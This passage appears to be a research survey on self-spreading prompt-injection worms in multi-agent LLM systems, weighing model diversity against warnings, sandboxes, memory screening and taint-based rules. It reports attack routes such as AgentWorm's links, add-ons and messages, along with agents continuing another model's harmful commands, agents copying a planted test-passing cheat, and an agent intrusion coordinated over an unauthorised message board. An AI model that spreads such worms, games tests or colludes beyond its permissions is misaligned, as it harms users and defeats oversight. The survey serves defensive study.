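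The results differ when agents produce ideas instead of judging them. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that teams in which some members had more authority produced a wider range of ideas when the members ran different models. Interdisciplinary teams had the least varied ideas of any team type when everyone ran one model and the most varied when the models were mixed, although that comparison covered only five topics. Mixing models may therefore preserve some independence in open-ended work. None of these studies tested whether it would make an agent less likely to follow another agent's instruction.

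### Continuing another model's work

Wu and colleagues at Tencent, who set up the infection matrix for mixed families, also tested a single handoff from one model to another. They used a version of Qwen3.8-27B with weakened refusals to begin 20 harmful tasks, in areas such as medical privacy and customer refunds. Qwen looked up the relevant records and wrote the harmful command, and the researchers saved the history before the command ran. They then gave a second model this history as if it were that model's own earlier work, with the single word "Continue". They counted harm only if the second model carried out the action.

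| Second model | Harm on an ordinary task | Harm after a direct request | Harm after Qwen's unfinished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |

Models from two other developers continued work that Qwen had begun. DeepSeek continued it in 17 of 20 cases, although it had obeyed only eight of the same requests when they came directly. The second Qwen also had weakened refusals and obeyed nearly every direct request, so the Qwen row doesn't show that a model is more easily led by its own family's writing.

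The finished command seems to have had more influence than the reasoning before it. When the researchers cut the history off earlier, DeepSeek did no harm in 60 attempts, but it stalled or left the task unresolved every time. GLM-5.3-Flash did harm in six of the 22 cases where the shortened history ended with a complete command, and in none of the other 38. Commands look much the same whichever model writes them, so they may influence models from other families more easily than a turn of phrase would.

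However, these models received the harmful plan as their own unfinished work, whereas a worm usually arrives in someone else's message. Wu and colleagues also didn't test whether the second model would pass the plan to a third.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one wrong test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests. Agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work, where Vaid had planted a cheat labelled as accepted. The cheat apparently came from GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, but Vaid also showed it to other models.

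Every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, and so did two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Among the OpenAI models, 96% of Luna agents cheated after seeing one accepted cheat, compared with 86% of GPT-4.1 agents and 58% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents.

So agents do imitate models from other families, but a very resistant model might interrupt this. It would be risky to assume that model will always be Claude, because Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

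Vaid didn't put the different models into one network. The larger experiment used networks of 256 agents, all running Luna, and each agent saw the code of six neighbours. But 64 agents in each network had been planted to always submit honest code, so the networks roughly resemble ones where a quarter of the agents run an immune model. Among the other agents, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat appeared to 30% three rounds later.

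The honest agents, a quarter of the network, were evidently too few to stop the spread. It is unclear how much they slowed it, because there was no network without them for comparison. They may even have encouraged some cheating. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty.

The agents in this network saw a trick that worked and wrote their own versions of it. No message contained instructions to copy it, so a worm, which does contain such instructions, would probably behave differently in such a network.

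### Three models and their preferences

*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) reports that preferences spread in a network of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-chat and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but faded along a chain of three agents that all ran DeepSeek-chat. Mixing models therefore appears to increase spread, contrary to the case for diversity, but this result depends heavily on how Liu measured spread and mostly disappears when the two groups are compared in the same way.

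Each agent's preferences are weights on five ways of answering a question, such as working step by step or using an analogy. Each weight sets how often the agent uses one of them.

1. The agent answers a task twice, using two approaches drawn according to its weights.
2. Another agent, the evaluator, picks the better answer.
3. The software raises the weight of the winning approach by 8% and lowers the weight of the losing one by 4%.
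4. After 20 rounds, Liu calculates how far the weights have moved:

γ = ‖w_after − w_before‖ / ‖w_before‖

Here w is the list of five weights, and the double bars mean its length as a vector. If γ is 0, the evaluator has changed nothing.

Three agents make six ordered pairs of evaluator and target. Liu put the six values of γ into a table, with a 1 on the diagonal for each agent's influence on itself, and calculated the table's spectral radius, which is its largest eigenvalue. The same quantity gives R when the table counts infections. Liu treats a value well above 1 as a cascade, in which preferences reinforce each other around the network. The mixed trio's spectral radius averaged 1.296 over four runs.

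As Liu acknowledges, the 1s on the diagonal make the value exceed 1 whenever the agents influence each other at all. If every γ is 0.15, each row of the table sums to 1 + 0.15 + 0.15, so the spectral radius is 1.3. Without the diagonal it would be 0.3, well below the usual epidemic threshold of 1, and by that standard preferences would die out in the mixed trio.

Liu calculated the damping in the same-model chain differently, by multiplying the three values of γ along the chain. The product is tiny whenever each value is well below 1. The table below shows both calculations for both trios. The products in the last row come from Liu's pairwise figures, and the mixed trio's product uses one representative run.

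| Measure | Three DeepSeek agents | GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Average γ between two agents | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Spectral radius | 1.391 | 1.296 |
| Spectral radius without the diagonal | 0.391 | 0.296 |
| Product of γ around the three agents | 0.005 | 0.003 |

In every row, the agents in the mixed trio influenced each other a little less than the three DeepSeek agents did, which, if anything, fits the case for diversity.

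Even that small difference may be noise. When Liu replaced the evaluators with coin flips, the weights moved about as much as before, with an average γ of 0.169 compared with 0.149 for the real evaluators in the mixed trio. Liu argues that the real evaluators still did more than chance, because the coin flips gave a spectral radius of only about 1.19. But an average γ of 0.169 would normally give about 1.34, so the two figures are hard to reconcile. The measure also ignores direction, so an agent that moved away from its evaluator's preference would count as just as influenced as one that moved towards it.

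The agents also had different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether a model's influence came from its training or its instructions. Liu told GPT-4o to prefer structured answers and Claude to prefer evidence, and gave DeepSeek a neutral prompt. The prompts alone don't explain the difference between the trios, because the three DeepSeek agents received the same set of prompts as the mixed trio.

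In one further run, all three models received the neutral prompt, and the spectral radius rose to 1.498. Liu explains the rise by arguing that the models already have similar preferences and that different prompts make them diverge. Their starting preferences were indeed almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 (1 means the same direction). But Liu reports no run of three DeepSeek agents with neutral prompts, so we can't tell from this run whether mixing the models raised or lowered the spectral radius.

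These preferences also behave very differently from a worm. Agents don't pass each other text to copy, and they can't refuse the influence, because the software adjusts their weights whenever an evaluator picks a winner. The study gives no good reason to expect a worm to spread better among different models.

### Attempted worms on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, connected tens of thousands of them at its peak. Frameworks such as OpenClaw can run many different models, so Moltbook probably mixed model families on a scale that no laboratory has tried. In a January 2026 risk assessment cited in *SHARE-BORNE AI VIRUS*, Riegler and Gautam counted 506 posts within 72 hours that carried prompt injections aimed at AI readers. This count doesn't show how many agents obeyed or repeated the posts. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook for self-spreading messages and found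 several attempts but no very successful spread.

Variety among the agents' models isn't needed to explain why persuasion alone failed on Moltbook. It also failed on the simulated social network that Papadopoulos and colleagues modelled on Moltbook. In each test there, the agents that the worm had to infect all ran the same model. The agents' wariness of social media and the many competing posts could explain both failures.

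Attackers may also have had little reason to build a worm. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that any post on such a site can reach any agent, so flooding the site with automated posts could be easier than persuading agents to repeat a message. A worm is more useful where the attacker can't reach the target directly, such as inside a company.

Moltbook has no same-model counterpart to compare it with. The closest comparison may be an unauthorised message board that OpenAI's agents used in 2026 during an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wu and colleagues at Tencent cite an investigation by METR and Redwood, two AI safety organisations, which found that the board had roughly 1,200 participants and that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Unsafe plans can evidently gain a large following among one developer's agents. But these agents had a reason to cooperate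 that Moltbook's readers lacked, because they were exchanging information that helped them with difficult tasks. Some may also have reached the same plan independently.

Moltbook could still provide evidence if someone recorded which model each agent ran. Researchers could then trace individual messages and compare how often agents repeated posts from their own model family and from others. They would have to account for how many posts each agent read and what its owner had told it to do.

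## Is mixing models a better defence than isolation, warnings or screening?

Against the text worms that researchers have tested, mixing models looks less effective than stopping agents from keeping what a worm writes into their files, and probably less effective than a well-targeted warning. But unlike warnings and screening, mixing models does not require the agent or anyone else to recognise the worm. To outlast a session, a worm has to get an agent to adopt its text, store it, load it again and send it on, and defenders have tried to block each of these steps.

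### Two warnings with very different results

At the adoption step, the easiest defence to add is a few sentences in the agent's settings about what to refuse. Zhang and colleagues collected three sets of such instructions from advice that OpenClaw users had published, and tested them against AgentWorm on four of their five models (all but Nemotron). The mildest set calls for general caution, such as checking before acting and distrusting links. The second adds that text from web pages, documents and other users is data, not instructions. The third also forbids the agent to change its own settings because of a channel message, a web page or an add-on's setup steps, and AgentWorm works by prompting such a change.

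| Instructions in the agent's settings | Web link | Add-on package | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 81% | 59% | 65% |
| General caution | 45% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Outside text is data | 45% | 75% | 40% | 53% |
| No changes to own settings | 25% | 50% | 35% | 37% |

Only the strictest set clearly helped. Each set had 60 trials, 20 per route, so the drop from 65% to 55% could be chance. The rise from 65% to 75% on the package route is a difference of two trials and could also be chance, although Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for it. Even with the strictest set, the four models' average fell only to about the level of Kimi-K2.5 with no warning (40%). When the strictest set failed, the agent had usually read the warning and the worm in the same settings file, given them equal weight, and followed the worm because its numbered steps were easier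 to act on.

The paragraph that gave near-total immunity in *Mind Viruses* was no longer or more sophisticated than these. It said that many agents carried self-spreading patterns of thought, that a request to do something and pass it on to the next agent was a sign of such a pattern, and that the agent should refuse and help stop the spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to develop action worms that could beat it, testing more than 150 messages on Claude Haiku 4.5 over 15 generations. The model that rewrote the messages could read the warned agents' responses. No version got past the first hop, and the best one, which was much subtler about copying, made that hop about 5% of the time. A few agents carried out the harmful action but refused to pass the message on.

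The results most likely differ because the warnings describe different things. Papadopoulos and colleagues' paragraph describes self-replication, which every worm of this kind must include instructions for. Zhang and colleagues' strictest set forbids one method of infection, and part of it applies only to "untrusted content". An agent may not apply that part to instructions that look like a coordinator's help with routine setup.

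The models also differed. The attempts to get past the warning paragraph all used Haiku, while AgentWorm's targets came from four other developers, and some of those models may follow warnings less reliably. AgentWorm could also arrive in an add-on package, its most successful route, and could try up to three times. Neither study tried the other's warning, so there is no direct test of these explanations.

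A warning about self-replication might make an agent refuse some legitimate requests, because office messages often ask the recipient to do something and pass the message on. In a mixed network, someone would also have to check that the wording works on every model.

A related defence labels text by its origin. Lee and Tiwari used software to put a tag in front of each message from another agent, so that the next model could tell it apart from a user's request. The tag did little alone but cut the spread sharply when combined with existing safeguards. This may be because a tag shows a model who wrote a message but not what to do about it. The software can tag messages for any model, but the tags may work better on some model families than on others.

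### Keeping the worm out of an agent's files

Limits on which commands an agent could run stopped AgentWorm's payload but barely affected its spread. OpenClaw writes files with a separate tool that the limits don't cover, so the worm could still get into the agent's settings. Zhang and colleagues point out that a payload needing no commands would still run.

A sandbox works better against this worm. It runs all of an agent's tools in a container and discards any file changes when the session ends. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the worm never reached the agent's real settings, so it never ran its payload or spread in a later session. There were few trials, but that hardly matters because the result depends on how the sandbox works rather than how a model behaves. A sandbox should therefore protect a weak model as well as a strong one.

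The sandbox stops AgentWorm because AgentWorm relies on its entry in the settings file. A worm doesn't need that file if the agent passes it on immediately. Zha and Wang's worm still spread without file-writing, so it might also spread among sandboxed agents. A sandbox that discards every change would presumably discard whatever the agent had legitimately learned, unless its owner provided another way to save it.

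Hardly anyone seems to use these controls. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected OpenClaw configuration files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and could parse 82. None enabled the sandbox, and only three limited commands. Fifty-one required authentication to connect to the agent, but that doesn't stop the worm, because it arrives in a session that has already passed that check. Files that people choose to publish aren't a random sample, so the true share with a sandbox is probably above zero.

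Inconvenience may be one reason. One user complained that approving commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day and went back to an older version. Another user found that permanently approving one harmless command accidentally approved the whole command line. Zhang and colleagues recommend turning the sandbox on by default.

*SHARE-BORNE AI VIRUS* tests screening an assistant's memory, which is less drastic than discarding it. A separate model reads the list of memories and answers yes or no to whether it shows signs of prompt injection. This check flagged all 104 infected lists and none of 104 lists of ordinary facts about users. But it also flagged all 24 lists to which the researchers had added a legitimate instruction, such as always confirming the total before placing an order.

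The researchers then changed the question to ask whether any instructions seemed to come from someone other than the user. The check still flagged every infected list, and false alarms fell to 4 of 24. Those four involved instructions such as archiving chat logs every week, which resembles data theft. The researchers apparently used the same 24 lists for both questions, so the error rate on new lists may be higher.

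With the original question, the check also caught all 12 lists in which a model had paraphrased the worm's instructions, but only one of the five that contained the worm's false belief without any instructions. It can therefore stop the spread while leaving some payloads in place, which is the reverse of what command limits do. A determined attacker would search for wording that fools the check, and these paraphrases did not come from such a search.

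Screening memory has an advantage over wiping it after an infection. The next infected document can reinfect a wiped assistant, but a check on every write to memory would block later infections as well as the first, provided it recognises the text.

### Limiting what an agent can do after reading

Zha and Wang propose a defence that doesn't depend on any model's judgement. The framework labels a file as tainted if its content came from an outsider, or from an agent that had read an outsider's text. It then applies this rule:

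tainted file + load into the context window + risky permissions → refuse

Risky permissions include sending messages, running commands and changing memory or settings. Ordinary software can still process a tainted file if it returns only a limited result, such as an error code. Three more rules cover other ways in:

- Agents can't change their core settings while running.
- New notes go into a waiting area. The framework moves them to trusted memory only if they fit a fixed format, come from an allowed source, carry little authority and expire after a set time.
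- An agent may read an email or another agent's message, but it then loses its risky permissions or needs approval to use them.

Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete the cycle of writing, reading and acting under these rules. The proof is short because the rules more or less forbid the cycle directly. A stored worm fails when the agent tries to load it, and a newly arrived one fails when the agent tries to act on it. How much protection this gives in practice depends on the proof's assumptions:

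- The framework controls every relevant read and every risky action.
- Labels survive restarts and stay with a file when someone renames it.
- The framework knows which files were clean at the start.
- Only something outside the model, such as a fixed test or a person's approval, can remove a label.

An agent with an unmonitored command line would break the first assumption. A user who approves every request without reading it would technically satisfy the last assumption but still let the worm through.

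In Zha and Wang's tests, the rules blocked every attack the two researchers had demonstrated and did not disrupt normal work. But they tested the defence on only one of their three frameworks and don't say how much it slowed the agents down. The rules could be a heavy burden where agents spend their time talking to each other, because an assistant that reads a supplier's message can't answer it until somebody approves the reply or the framework resets its context. The rules would work with any mix of models, though, and an agent that followed them wouldn't need its neighbours to do the same, because it would treat their messages as untrusted.

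### Watching the whole network

An operator who can read every message can look for infected agents directly. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to tell planted attackers from honest agents that the attackers have converted. The detector tracks how each agent's messages change from round to round. It also checks the agent's neighbours, because an infection has to come from one of them. If an agent looks infected but has no suspicious neighbours, either it is a false alarm or the detector missed the neighbour that infected it. The system then replaces suspected attackers with copies of a healthy agent and has a language model correct the converted agents' replies.

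The table shows the share of agents that were wrong or misbehaving after three rounds of messages.

| Attack | GPT-4o-mini, no defence | GPT-4o-mini, INFA-Guard | Qwen3-235B, no defence | Qwen3-235B, INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading arguments, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 23.3% | 79.3% | 13.4% |
| Misleading arguments, general knowledge | 41.0% | 15.0% | 58.3% | 20.0% |
| Misleading arguments, school mathematics | 18.0% | 6.7% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
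| Malicious tools | 67.5% | 2.1% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3% | 6.1% | 44.0% | 8.7% |

Zhou and colleagues write that INFA-Guard had the lowest rate in every scenario, but an earlier defence called AgentSafe had a lower rate against malicious tools on Qwen (0.3%). INFA-Guard increased the models' input text by about 7% and their output text by 9%. Without retraining, it cut the rate in a network of 50 agents from 17.3% to 9.2%.

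This is only indirect evidence about worms, because the attackers were planted agents that argued for wrong answers or misused tools, and their messages didn't have to copy themselves. The detector needs at least one round of messages before it can act, and by then a worm may already have spread to another agent. It also needs one operator who can see the whole network, which suits a company's own team of agents better than assistants that belong to different people.

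INFA-Guard could also undermine a policy of mixing models. When it replaces an attacker, it copies everything from a healthy agent, including the underlying model. In a mixed network, each replacement could make the agents more alike. In the published tests, each network ran either GPT-4o-mini or Qwen, so the results don't show how often this would happen.

### How mixing compares

Zhang and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison with mixing. The table gives the share of AgentWorm's original success that remains under each defence. The figures for mixing are calculated, not measured, and assume families of equal size.

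| Defence | Share of original success that remains |
|---|---|
| Command limits | 92% |
| General caution | 85% |
| Outside text is data | 82% |
| No changes to own settings | 57% |
| Sandbox | 0% |
| Two families, worm never crosses | 50% |
| Two families, worm crosses half as easily as it spreads within one | 75% |
| Five families, worm never crosses | 20% |
| Five families, worm crosses half as easily as it spreads within one | 60% |

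The figure for command limits counts agents that passed the worm on, while the figures for warnings count complete attacks, so small differences between the two measures mean little.

AgentWorm crossed between model families. If a worm could never do that, using five families would be a better defence than all three of Zhang and colleagues' warnings. Mixing models is more promising against an attack tuned to one model. It would limit the damage even if nobody had noticed the attack, whereas a warning about self-spreading ideas might not.

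Mixing models also doesn't change the components that agents share, such as a retriever or an add-on marketplace. Removing AgentWorm's infected package from the marketplace would protect agents on every model.

Mixing models can also weaken a network if a company adds models that are easier to infect than the one it already runs. The mixed network may be worse at its job, too, as one mixed team was at arithmetic in *The Cost of Consensus*.

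Mixing models also adds routine expense and work. Each extra family usually means another supplier to pay and another company that receives confidential text. Developers have to adapt prompts and tools to each model. AgentWorm's trials suggest this can be awkward, since many of the failures on DeepSeek-V3.2 and Minimax came from output that the software couldn't parse. The company also has to repeat its security tests for each family, and again after every update. A sandbox needs much less of this work, because it works the same way whatever the model does.

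### Where to put a resistant model

A company that can afford only a few agents running a very resistant model will probably gain more by choosing their positions in the network carefully than by scattering them. This inference is based on how worms spread, not on a test of placement.

Suppose a company runs 20 agents, and one of them reads all outside email and summarises it for the others. The usual model adopts a worm 60% of the time and a more resistant one 5% of the time. If the company gives the resistant model to the agent that reads the email, an incoming worm has a 5% chance of getting in. If it gives the resistant model to an agent chosen at random, the chance is still about 57% on average.

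The gateway only works if the other agents see its summaries and not the original emails. A shared folder, an add-on or an employee who pastes in a document can bypass it. An attacker can also keep trying. If each new text independently has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 does is 64%. A worm that gets past the most resistant model will probably also do well against the weaker ones behind it. In Gray Swan's competition, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 did well against weaker models. The agents inside therefore need some protection too.

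Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a version of their coding team with something close to a gateway, but without a more resistant model in it. The infected agent could message only one teammate, so its idea could reach the rest only through that teammate. Few agents adopted the idea, although it got through in some trials. The researchers had developed the messages for a team in which the infected agent could reach everyone, so messages written for the narrower route might have done better. The result suggests that a bottleneck slows a worm even when every agent runs the same model.

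Where agents share documents, the best place for a resistant model may be the assistant whose writing the most people read. *SHARE-BORNE AI VIRUS* recommends screening such assistants' documents first, because a few assistants caused most infections. In the large workflows, the most prolific fifth of infected assistants caused 65% to 80% of infections on three of the models, but only 49% on GPT-5.6 Luna, where no assistant infected more than three others. Careful placement would therefore help less in a network whose agents are already fairly resistant.

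### Defences in combination

Researchers have tested a few combinations of defences. Zhang and colleagues stopped every attack with a sandbox and command limits together, but the sandbox alone did the same. Zha and Wang blocked the attacks they tested by applying four rules together. The Cowpox experiment with infectious images combined a defence with a mix of models and retrievers.

Other combinations are still proposals. Zhang and colleagues suggest a separate zone in the context window for untrusted text, along with security reviews and publishers' signatures for add-ons. *SHARE-BORNE AI VIRUS* suggests letting assistants contact only approved outside addresses, which would cut them off from the attacker's server. The worm would then have to rely on what each assistant remembered.

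These studies don't directly compare mixing models with warnings, sandboxes or memory checks, because the experiments on those three defences ran one model per network. Mixing might add most to a sandbox, which doesn't stop a worm that spreads within a single session. It might add less to a good warning, because both work mainly by making agents less likely to adopt the worm's text. If a warning made every model refuse, mixing would add little protection.

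A company could also run all its agents on one model and use a model from another family to check what they store. The memory check in *SHARE-BORNE AI VIRUS* already resembles this, because the checking model comes from a different developer than any of the assistants' models. A worm's text would have to work on the agents' model and also get past the checking model. The company would pay for an extra call each time an agent saved something, but it wouldn't have to adapt its agents to several models. A worm could still get past both models if the two families shared a weakness.
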